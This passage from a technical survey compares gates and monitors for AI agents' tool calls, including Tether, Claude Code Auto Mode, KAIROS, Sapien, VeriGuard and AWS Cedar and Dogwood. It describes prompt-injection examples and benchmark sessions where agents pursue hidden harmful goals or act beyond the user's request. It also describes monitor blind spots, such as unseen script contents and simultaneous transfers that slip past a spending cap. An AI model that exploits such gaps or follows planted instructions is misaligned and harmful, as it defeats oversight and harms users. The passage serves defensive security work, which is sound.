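Each proof has to cover action sequences of any length. Let exec(*S*₀, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) be the state that results when the agent starts in state *S*₀ and takes the allowed actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. If *B* is the set of bad states, the theorem is

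for every *m* and every sequence *a*₁…*a*ₘ, exec(*S*₀, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) ∉ *B*.

For the first invariant, a state is bad if the context's label is Secret. The labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Only two actions can change the context's label, reading data and receiving it from the network, and the policy denies both when the data is secret. So if the label is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards, and by induction it never becomes Secret. The full invariant also covers secrets that the agent has copied to other files, so its proof must also show that labels follow the data.

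The proofs assume the initial labels are correct. The policy assigns these labels by file name and treats any unlisted file as public and trusted, so it doesn't protect a password stored in one.

They also take the abstract actions as given. If Tether misses a copy, the monitor uses the wrong label and may correctly apply the policy to an incorrect account of what happened. Nobody has proved that the translation is right, and a proof would be difficult because programs can move data between files in many ways. Sistla and colleagues instead test it on randomly generated chains of file operations with a known flow of data. The test software writes each chain both as a list of abstract actions and as a shell script that performs each step by a randomly chosen method. It then runs the script in Tether and compares the resulting labels and decisions with the correct ones. Mismatches reveal bugs,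 but the tests can't prove that there are none.

### How Auto Mode decides

Claude Code by default used to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. Auto Mode replaces most of the requests with three levels of checking:

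- A fixed list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. Users can add narrow rules of their own.
- Edits to files inside the project also go through, because the user can review them later in the version history.
- Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, which is a language model with a long prompt.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons step by step before making a final decision.

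The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. The agent therefore can't argue for a dangerous action, and an injection in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. With this limited input, however, the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

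Developers write additional rules as ordinary prose. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes "soft deny" rules, which a user's explicit request can override, from "hard deny" rules, which it cannot. Both kinds depend on how the language model reads them. For a fixed block, developers can use separate permission rules, which Claude Code checks deterministically before it calls the classifier.

### The replay

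The recorded sessions come from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks in 88 small Linux environments, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in 10 larger ones that resemble production systems. The agent does only its assigned task in a harmless session, but also pursues a hidden harmful goal in an attack session.

Sistla and colleagues rebuilt the environments and replayed the sessions step by step. They used two versions of an open-source implementation of Auto Mode, both running on Claude Sonnet 5. One had the default rules, and the other also had Tether's policy and labels in its prompt.

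| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
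| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's advantage comes mostly from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless sessions as Tether did. A team whose work resembles LinuxArena might reasonably prefer Auto Mode with the policy.

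Having the policy made Auto Mode less intrusive but no better at catching attacks overall. The default version often blocked file edits that the task description explicitly allowed, and the policy prevented many of these blocks. But the model applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently and sometimes allowed requests to hosts that were not on it, which a list lookup would have blocked. Its verdict on the same session could also change from one run to the next.

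Neither version caught attacks inside scripts whose behaviour isn't clear from the command line. Anthropic's prompt includes an instruction to evaluate the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier in the session, but the classifier can't do this when the script's text isn't in its input. Tether doesn't need the text, because it observes what the script does.

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent edited a protected file that the task didn't mention, for example because installing a package changed the list of user accounts. In seven others, it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 denials correct under the policy and suggest asking the user instead of blocking. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search through every file on the machine, which also opens the secret files. The trace doesn't show whether the search used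 anything in them.

Attacks are presumably much rarer in real use than in the benchmarks. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop nearly 50 harmless sessions for each attack it caught, and Auto Mode with the policy would stop about 40.

### Reasons to discount the result

Tether's 100% applies only to sessions it can follow. The replay left out sessions that included background actions or actions Tether doesn't model, or that needed services the researchers couldn't simulate. MonitoringBenchHonest has 550 harmless and 550 attack sessions (Küçükkurt and Elasky, 2026, *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*), so the replay covered 40% of the harmless ones and 36% of the attacks. Selecting sessions by what Tether can model, rather than by what Auto Mode can judge, favours Tether.

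The researchers had also fitted the policy to the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tried them on benchmark sessions, and the model revised them until they satisfied the invariants without blocking too much harmless work. Sistla and colleagues sensibly chose the labels for each task from its description, without using information about the attack, but the shared rules were tuned on the kind of session later used as the test. Catching all 344 attacks therefore doesn't establish a true miss rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence, as it would if the attacks had been entirely new.

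The version of Auto Mode with the policy may have been at a disadvantage, because Sistla and colleagues entered the policy as soft rules. A user's explicit request or a built-in exception can override a soft rule. Hard rules, or Claude Code's fixed permission rules for hosts, might have caught some of the requests that got through, but the replay doesn't show how many.

Ray's point about recordings of agents without a gate applies to both monitors, because the sessions don't show how agents respond to being blocked. If honest agents usually find another way to finish their tasks, many of the false alarms would do little harm.

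Sistla and colleagues ran a separate test with an agent that actively tried to get past Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor, as they found and fixed gaps in the tracing, which the Lean proofs don't cover. The test counted only actions that Tether models. The 0% figure comes from one attacking model, tested against a version they had repaired with the help of that model's earlier attacks.

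### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's March post counts single actions instead of whole sessions, and reports the classifier's quick first pass separately:

| Test set | Measure | First pass alone | Complete classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
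| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses on real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a set of code changes, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

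The 0.4% is compatible with the replay, where 9.7% of harmless sessions had false alarms. If each call has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a session with 25 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one. But the two tests used different models and kinds of work, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

By August 2026, Anthropic had made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which an obviously dangerous command replaced one approval request partway through a coding session. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases only Auto Mode blocked the command, and in six only the human did. Testers also became less careful as the session went on, with refusals falling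 from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own systems. Even so, the difference is so large that routine human approval looks like a weak standard for judging any monitor. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

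Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tried to defeat the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections against Claude models with Auto Mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is little evidence about Auto Mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

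### Sessions that rules cannot judge

Some attacks look exactly like permitted work at the level of files and network connections. An agent that is supposed to repair a login page has to edit its code, and Tether detects the same write to the same file whether the edit fixes a flaw or adds one. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions as needing this kind of judgement about content. No rule about data flows can block the harmful edits in these sessions without also blocking harmless ones.

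A further 36.3% and 71.5% involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect when an agent starts to use these, and can block them altogether or ask the user, but it doesn't yet follow what happens inside them. On LinuxArena this gap is much larger than the one for content, although better tracing could eventually close it. Until then, a rule against all database access also stops an agent whose job is to update the database.

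Auto Mode doesn't necessarily fill the gap for content. It can read code, but it lets edits inside the project through without calling the classifier and relies on someone to review them later. Sistla and colleagues suggest combining Tether with classifiers that infer abstract actions from content, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifiers' accuracy.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a combination of this general kind in *KAIROS*. KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine and can hold its file changes and network requests, which adds about two milliseconds per operation. Fixed rules release or refuse the actions they can decide and defer the rest, and the agent continues as if the deferred actions had happened. Before any effects of a deferred action leave the machine, a language model or a person reviews what the agent has done since and decides whether to release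 the action.

In the paper's example, an online guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects do this, so blocking all such scripts would disrupt ordinary work. KAIROS keeps the script out of the real project and lets the agent continue working in a copy. When the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider, a rule blocks the request, which gives the reviewer good reason to discard the script. As in Tether, a request can't be deferred if the agent needs the reply, so the reviewer has to decide on it before it goes out.

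The reviewer is fallible, but it can release only actions the rules have deferred and can never overturn a refusal. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer, KAIROS cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks without an attack. A strict version that refused every deferred action completed only 42.7% and was not measurably more secure against these fixed attacks.

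When the agent was weaker and the attacker kept rewriting the injections, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as authorised. Hempel and colleagues replaced the virtual machine with an adapter because the tools in these benchmarks exist only in software. The figures therefore measure the rules and the reviewer but not the isolation.

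KAIROS defers an action when it can't trace an important value, such as a recipient or a command, to a trusted source, or when sensitive data may be going to the wrong place. A harmful edit to a file that the user named can pass both tests. The rules would then release the edit without sending it to the reviewer.

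## Studies of turning intentions into enforceable policies

Every guarantee so far applies to a written policy. Even a perfect gate will permit a harmful action if the policy does. Palumbo and colleagues therefore assume that FORGE's policy accurately represents what the user wants, and they exclude any harm that the policy allows.

Policies that match intentions are hard to write for agents because the task changes with every request. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance. For an agent with a payment tool, however, the same transfer is correct if the user asked it to refund last week's sender and unauthorized if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Requests also contain words such as "sensitive" and "harmful". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the meaning of these words depends on context and that formal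 policy languages cannot express it.

### Policies written by hand

Writing policies by hand takes a lot of work, even for fixed programs. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, gives every process and file a label and denies any access that no rule allows. A policy for a whole system needs many thousands of rules, and one missing rule can stop a legitimate program. Linux distributors reduce this work by writing one policy for all their users, and Red Hat's default policy confines selected services while leaving most programs that a user starts largely unconfined. Administrators can also run a tool called audit2allow, which uses logged refusals to generate rules that would allow the refused actions. This saves effort, but if a refusal was correct, the new rule allows an action that should be blocked.

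Policies learned from agents' behaviour have a similar weakness. *AgentGuardian* (2026) derives access rules from recorded runs. When smaller models did the planning in those runs, their mistakes carried over into the rules.

Writing rules by hand is still practical for an agent with a narrow job. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for responding to agents' safety incidents, used 25 rules for 750 coding tasks and 25 for 210 computer-use tasks. GPT-5 also wrote rules, which worked well overall without correction, though some were too specific to the examples it had seen and others were too abstract. Those examples came from the same dataset as the test tasks, so the results may overstate how well GPT-5's rules would work on other tasks.

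Longer policies are harder to cover. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded checks for 23 of those rules. These approaches also don't help with a policy that only one request needs, because users are unlikely to write 20 rules to have one email sent.

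### What it means for a policy to match a request

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. Let *N* be the natural-language source, such as a request or a company rule, and *P* the formal policy. They match if, for every state *s* that the system can reach and every action *a*,

*N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* permits *a* in *s*.

Suppose the request is to email Alice a summary of notes.md. A policy that allows email to anyone at the company fails the criterion because it permits an email to Carol, which weakens security. A policy that also requires the word "summary" in the subject line fails too, because it blocks an acceptable email with the subject "Notes" and so makes the agent less useful.

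No program can check the criterion directly, because natural language is ambiguous and so *N* doesn't settle every case. The paper splits the difficulty into three open problems:

- Grounding. The policy needs a vocabulary of named conditions with fixed interpretations. Someone has to decide which files count as sensitive and which websites count as trusted, since the request rarely does.
- Checkability. Even with a fixed vocabulary, any automatic comparison of *N* and *P* can be wrong. Restricting how people phrase their rules, or which policies the system accepts, might make the comparison reliable enough to be worth combining with exact enforcement.
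- Synthesis. A translator from *N* to *P* should come with a bound on how far the two can still differ, and should be able to update *P* as the task develops.

Most existing systems that turn intentions into policies rely on a language model whose output nobody validates. The systems below differ in what the model is allowed to read and in what happens to its output before enforcement begins.

### A new policy for each request

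*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. The model reads the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't read the emails or files themselves, so an injection inside them cannot reach it. Even an email address could carry an instruction, so the developer has to choose the trusted context with care.

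An example from Conseca shows how a plausible policy can fail to match the user's intent. Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send email only from Alice, to a work.com address, with "urgent" in the subject. This blocks a reply with the subject "Server down". The model also explains that the recipient must be one of the users in the work email list, but the condition accepts any address at the domain. Conseca relies on experts to check that explanations match the conditions, and developers can ask users to approve the policy before the task starts.

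Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using an agent that ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned all changes. The researchers also planted an email that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to do whatever urgent emails asked. Because the test used only one planted email, it illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how often it works.

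### Sapien's policies with memory

Conseca checks each call separately, so it can't require a refund to match a payment that the agent has looked up. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) adds the memory of earlier calls that this requires. Both Conseca authors also co-wrote *Sapien*.

Before the agent starts, a model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation. It drafts a policy, and a second call to the model checks the draft against a list of common mistakes. The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls, which can include sequences, alternatives, repetition and two interleaved subtasks. Short Python functions add conditions on the arguments.

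During the task, Sapien tracks the agent's progress through the pattern and the results of earlier calls that the policy refers to by name. A call sometimes fits more than one part of the pattern. For instance, if the agent has to forward an invoice and answer a question from Bob, its first inbox search could belong to either job. Sapien tracks both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

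#### Emailing Alice a summary

For the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the policy looks like this in outline:

```
read_file(path="notes.md")@doc
  . send_email(to="alice@corp.com", body=PREDICATE(is_summary))

def is_summary(body):
    return verify_with_ai("Does the email faithfully summarise
                           the document?", doc.result, body)
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@doc` stores the result of the first call. Suppose notes.md contains a planted instruction for the agent to send the file to eve@evil.com.

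1. At the start, the only permitted call is to read notes.md. Sapien would refuse an email at this point, even one to Alice.
2. The agent reads the file, and Sapien stores its contents as `doc`.
3. The agent follows the planted line and proposes an email to Eve. The address doesn't match, so Sapien refuses and explains why.
4. The agent proposes an email to Alice. The address matches, so Sapien asks a language model the yes-or-no question in `is_summary`. The model sees the document and the email body, but not the rest of the session.
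5. If the answer is yes, the email goes out. The pattern is then complete, and Sapien refuses any further call.

The planted line might also fool the model that answers the question. Sapien requires both that the fixed conditions hold and that the model answers yes, so a wrong yes only removes the extra restriction. An attacker could then influence what Alice reads, but could not change the recipient or send a second email. If the model wrongly answers no, Sapien blocks a good summary.

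#### What the policies rule out

Tiffany and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch. They used the tasks that the agent could no longer complete to find where policies were too tight. To find where policies were too loose, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question was answered in the attacker's favour. These assumptions make the test stricter than a live attack.

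They used AgentDojo, with 949 pairs of task and attack, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools. They wrote 212 attacks for Toolathlon. For comparison, a model wrote a simple list of allowed tools for each task. The AgentDojo ranges cover four recent models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Measure | No policy | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
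| AgentDojo attacks ruled out | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks ruled out | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The tool list does badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. With Sapien, agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than without a policy, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The researchers had removed every Toolathlon agent's tool for running arbitrary Python code, because no condition on the tool's arguments could have controlled it.

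Most of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of content, such as a false statement in a file that the agent was supposed to write. The other 16% on Toolathlon resulted from errors in the policy, which could have been written more strictly in Sapien's own language. Often the policy specified the folder for a new file but not the file's name, so an attacker could change other files in that folder.

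Policies that were too strict usually came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer had never seen. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". Agents recovered from such refusals far more often on Toolathlon than on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, they got past 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals were followed by a permitted call, mostly because the task required the blocked call.

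### Policies that change during a task

A policy writer that sees only the request cannot plan for "do the tasks on my TODO list". Sapien leaves a hole in the pattern, lets the agent fetch the list, and then has the model fill the hole using the list's contents. This exposes the policy writer to outside text, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the decision to the list, so an attacker who can edit it could add a malicious task without needing an injection. In their security test, they assumed that a hole filled from attacker-controlled text permits everything.

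Shi and colleagues accept more exposure in Progent by letting the policy-writing model read tool results whenever it proposes an update. As a precaution, the model first decides, without seeing the latest result, whether an update is needed.

Progent's solver determines exactly whether a policy update adds permissions, and waives approval only if it adds none. It does not check whether the update matches the user's intent. In Progent's main example, the policy at one stage allows Slack messages to anyone, and an update restricts them to the user's own account. An update that restricted them to an attacker's account would also pass without approval, because it too permits nothing new. Progent depends on the model to choose restrictions that match the user's intent.

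### Well formed, proved and right

Developers can check a generated policy in three ways, which catch different mistakes. They can test whether it is well formed, meaning that it follows the language's grammar and refers to tools and arguments that exist. They can prove that it satisfies a stated invariant, such as "no email leaves the company". Or they can compare it with what the user wanted. Here are three faulty policies for the email to Alice:

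| Fault | Well formed? | Keeps email inside the company? | Matches the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It restricts an argument called "recipient", but the tool's argument is "to" | No | No | No |
| It allows any recipient | Yes | No | No |
| It allows alan@corp.com instead of alice@corp.com | Yes | Yes | No |

A misnamed argument caused one of the gaps in Sapien's AgentDojo policies. Tiffany and colleagues note that a check against the tool definitions would have caught it.

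#### How often generated policies are wrong

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) measured Claude's errors in translating 372 access-control statements into Rego, a widely used policy language. The statements were not written for agents, and Claude saw only the statement being translated, with no untrusted text. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style and error checker, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

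With a single prompt, the model produced a policy for 77 of the 372 statements. All 77 policies compiled, but only 57 passed every check, or 15.3% of all statements. A longer procedure raised that share to 50.3%. It first extracts who may do what to which resource and under what conditions, then writes the policy and sends errors back to the model for repair. Most of the gain came from producing a policy more often, but the pass rate also rose from 74.0% to 90.9% on the 77 statements that both methods handled.

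Some policies compiled despite serious omissions. Five of the 77 statements concerned people's own records, and the single-prompt policies included an ownership condition for only two of them. Without that condition, a rule meant to let patients read their own prescriptions lets them read everyone's. The longer procedure got all five right because it uses ordinary code to look for phrases such as "their own" and reject a policy that lacks the matching condition. These samples are tiny, and the passing rate may still overstate correctness because the procedure builds its tests from the same extracted parts as the policy. A condition lost during extraction can therefore be missing from both.

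Mondl and colleagues use a model to write policies from the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the organisation's policy documents. An exact software check rejects policies with syntax errors, unknown names or contradictions, and a second model judges whether the meaning matches the source.

They then replayed recorded runs of the medical-records agent against the result. In one set of harmless tasks, the policy would have blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often were one requiring the agent to restate the patient before a change and one requiring confirmation. The agent might have complied if a gate had told it to, but replaying recorded runs cannot test this. The experiment therefore shows that the policy covers many rules, but not that an agent can work under it. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off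 protections that interfere too much.

#### A proof about the wrong conditions

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and prove something about each policy. A model reads the user's safety request and a description of the agent. It writes a Python function that allows or denies actions, and also a set of formal conditions that the function must meet. After automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove

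{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post},

which means that if the conditions *C*_pre hold when the function *p* starts, it finishes with the conditions *C*_post satisfied. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

For the request "no emails to non-company addresses", *C*_post might require a denial whenever an address in the "to" field is outside the company. If the model omitted copied recipients, the proof would succeed even though the policy would still let data out. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm that the conditions express the user's intent. VeriGuard can prompt the user to resolve ambiguities, but when nobody is available to answer, it selects the most plausible interpretation.

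The proof also assumes that the function's inputs are correct. While the agent runs, another model extracts those inputs from the agent's text, which may include untrusted content. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text identifies one recipient only by the name "Dona Jhonson", but the expected output is the address dona@example.com. The verified function would then check an address that the extractor had made up.

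On the benchmark ASB, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four models. Every attack also failed when a model judged each action directly, without a function or proof. VeriGuard's advantage was that it completed more tasks, 63.3% compared with 40.2% when both methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof step. The proof may help against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, but these results give no evidence that it stopped any.

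In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes policies based on tool descriptions, harmless runs and earlier attacks, and a solver admits only those that preserve a fixed set of security invariants. This resembles the refinement of Tether's policy against its seven invariants. Fixing the invariants in advance prevents the model from weakening them to make a proof easier, but a policy can satisfy every invariant and still allow the email to Alan.

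### Asking people to approve a policy

That leaves the user, who knows what the request meant. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that people are poor at reviewing single actions. Approving one policy per task would interrupt users less, and Tsai and Bagdasarian expect it to cause less fatigue, but they didn't test this. A policy is also harder to read than a command. Someone who read only the explanation of Alice's email policy would wrongly think that it limited replies to listed colleagues.

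Shi and colleagues found that no attack succeeded with manual review, but they assumed a reviewer who never gives unrestricted access to a highly sensitive tool such as send_money and who rejects every malicious address. The result is therefore not evidence about real users. Approving everything automatically let only 1.0% of attacks succeed, so good and bad reviewers would score almost the same on this benchmark.

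Sapien returns refusals to the agent and doesn't ask the user to approve anything. Tiffany and colleagues suggest giving the user a limited role in future versions. If someone asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox has emails from two Bobs, Sapien currently permits a reply to either, including one that an attacker controls. It could instead ask which Bob the user means before it writes the policy. Most people can answer that correctly without reading any code.

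## Evidence from deployed products and real attacks

Several companies now offer gates for agents' tool calls. Their documentation explains the mechanisms in detail, but there is very little public evidence about how the gates perform when customers use them. There is more evidence about attacks on agent products, including some products that had fixed rules in place.

### A gate that judges one call at a time

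Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched AgentCore Policy in 2025. It works at a gateway between an agent and its remote tools, outside the agent's software. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call except those the policy's rules permit.

Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access control in ordinary applications. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (the user or program making the request) on a resource, and may add conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. In one of AWS's examples, a "permit" rule covers refunds below $500 and a "forbid" rule covers orders more than 90 days old:

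| Refund | Age of order | "Permit" applies? | "Forbid" applies? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 days | yes | no | allow |
| $200 | 120 days | yes | yes | deny |
| $800 | 10 days | no | no | deny |

The order of the rules makes no difference. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so it would allow a hundred $200 refunds in a row if each one passed on its own.

In this example, the order date is an argument that the language model fills in. If the model supplies a false date, the "forbid" rule doesn't apply, and a small refund goes through unless the tool itself checks the order record. For another rule, about discounts, AWS distinguishes the customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model can't change, from the order quantity, which comes from the model's call.

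The gateway checks only the traffic that customers route through it, so a script that an agent runs on a server can act there unchecked. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a separate tool for this case. The tool runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the system and checks every operation they request against a Cedar policy.

### How AWS verified Cedar

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS checked the engine that makes these decisions. The company wrote the engine's main parts twice, as a short model in Lean, the proof language that Tether also uses, and as production code in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, and the production code has 15,693, including parsers, optimisations and error messages.

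They proved seven properties of the model. Four of them confirm the decision rule: a "forbid" rule always overrides "permit" rules, Cedar denies a request that no rule permits, every allowed request matches a "permit" rule, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The other three are that Cedar can safely skip rules irrelevant to a request, that a rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, and that every computation finishes.

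To check that the production code matches the Lean model, software runs both on millions of randomly generated combinations of rules, data and requests every day and compares the results. The proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. These comparisons, along with direct tests of the production code, exposed another 21. Six of those 21 were found by testing the parser, which has no Lean model.

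Cedar's theorems apply to a model that the production code should match, while Tether's apply to the code itself. Disselkoen and colleagues chose this method because code generated from Lean would be hard to debug and the tools for verifying Rust code directly were too limited. The 21 bugs are good evidence that the tests work, but we can't tell from them how many remain.

Cedar is designed to ignore any rule that causes an error, for example because it refers to a missing field, and to decide using the others. When Cedar serves as a gate, ignoring a "permit" rule can only block more calls, but ignoring a "forbid" rule may let through a call that the rule should have stopped. AgentCore Policy reduces this risk by deriving a schema from the tools' descriptions and validating each rule against it.

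### What Cedar's analysis can answer

Cedar has no general loops and no memory of past requests, so software can translate its rules into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, can then answer questions about every possible request at once. To compare two sets of rules, the software has the solver search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that encoding and solving such questions took an average of 75.1 milliseconds on their example policies.

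AWS gives examples of four kinds of mistake that the analysis detects:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule can never apply | It permits refunds if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum |
| A condition always holds | The order quantity must be at least 100 or less than 100 |
| One rule cancels another | One permits Gold customers' refunds below $100, but another forbids their refunds below $500 |
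| An edit loosens the policy | An exception that excluded all limited-edition products from a discount now excludes them only in orders above 200 units |

In the last example, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the change look like a tightening. Ray proved that the first check is impossible in general for policies with two unrestricted counters. Cedar avoids that problem because its rules have no counters.

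These answers also depend on the translation being correct. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that small encoding mistakes "can silently compromise soundness or completeness" and presents a framework for proving each analysis correct. The presentation *Lean* reports such proofs for Cedar's verification queries, but lists the SMT encoder and solver among the parts that are still trusted.

The analysis can show an administrator that an edit permits more discounts, but not whether the company wanted that. The same limit applies when AgentCore Policy generates rules from plain English. A language model drafts the rules, and the validator and the analysis return errors for the model to correct. AWS reports that this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

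### Dogwood and the three transfers

Cedar can't enforce a running total, because that requires a record of earlier calls. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on past events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that a rule can depend on whether an event happened within a time window, how often it happened, how many different values occurred, or what those values add up to. Dogwood computes the result from the event log and passes it to Cedar as an extra fact before Cedar decides.

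Such rules can make the gate depend less on what the model supplies. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account returned by an earlier lookup in the same session, so the agent can't send money to an account number it made up.

The log records requests and responses as separate events. A response appears only after the tool has finished successfully, and this delay can defeat a spending cap. In AWS's example, the cap is $5,000 and an agent makes three transfers of $2,000 at the same time:

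| Transfer | Sum of responses so far | Rule on responses | Sum of requests, including this one | Rule on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

When the gate checks the third transfer, none of the transfers has finished, so a rule that sums responses allows all $6,000. A rule that sums requests stops the third transfer. *Token Budgets* found the same race condition among child agents with a shared budget, and Privy, whose software manages digital wallets, documents it in its own product. Privy updates its totals only after it signs a request, so several simultaneous requests may all pass.

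Counting requests can also cause the rule to block a transfer that would have stayed within the cap. If the gate allows a transfer and the bank then rejects it, the request stays in the log and uses up part of the cap, leaving less for later transfers.

Some rules can't simply check requests instead of completed calls. Another of AWS's examples limits each approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. Two simultaneous transfers could apparently both use the same approval, since neither has completed when the gate checks the other. But if the rule checked for requests instead, it would count the transfer under review and block it. AWS advises customers to wait for a response before making a call that depends on it, but an agent under an attacker's influence might not wait.

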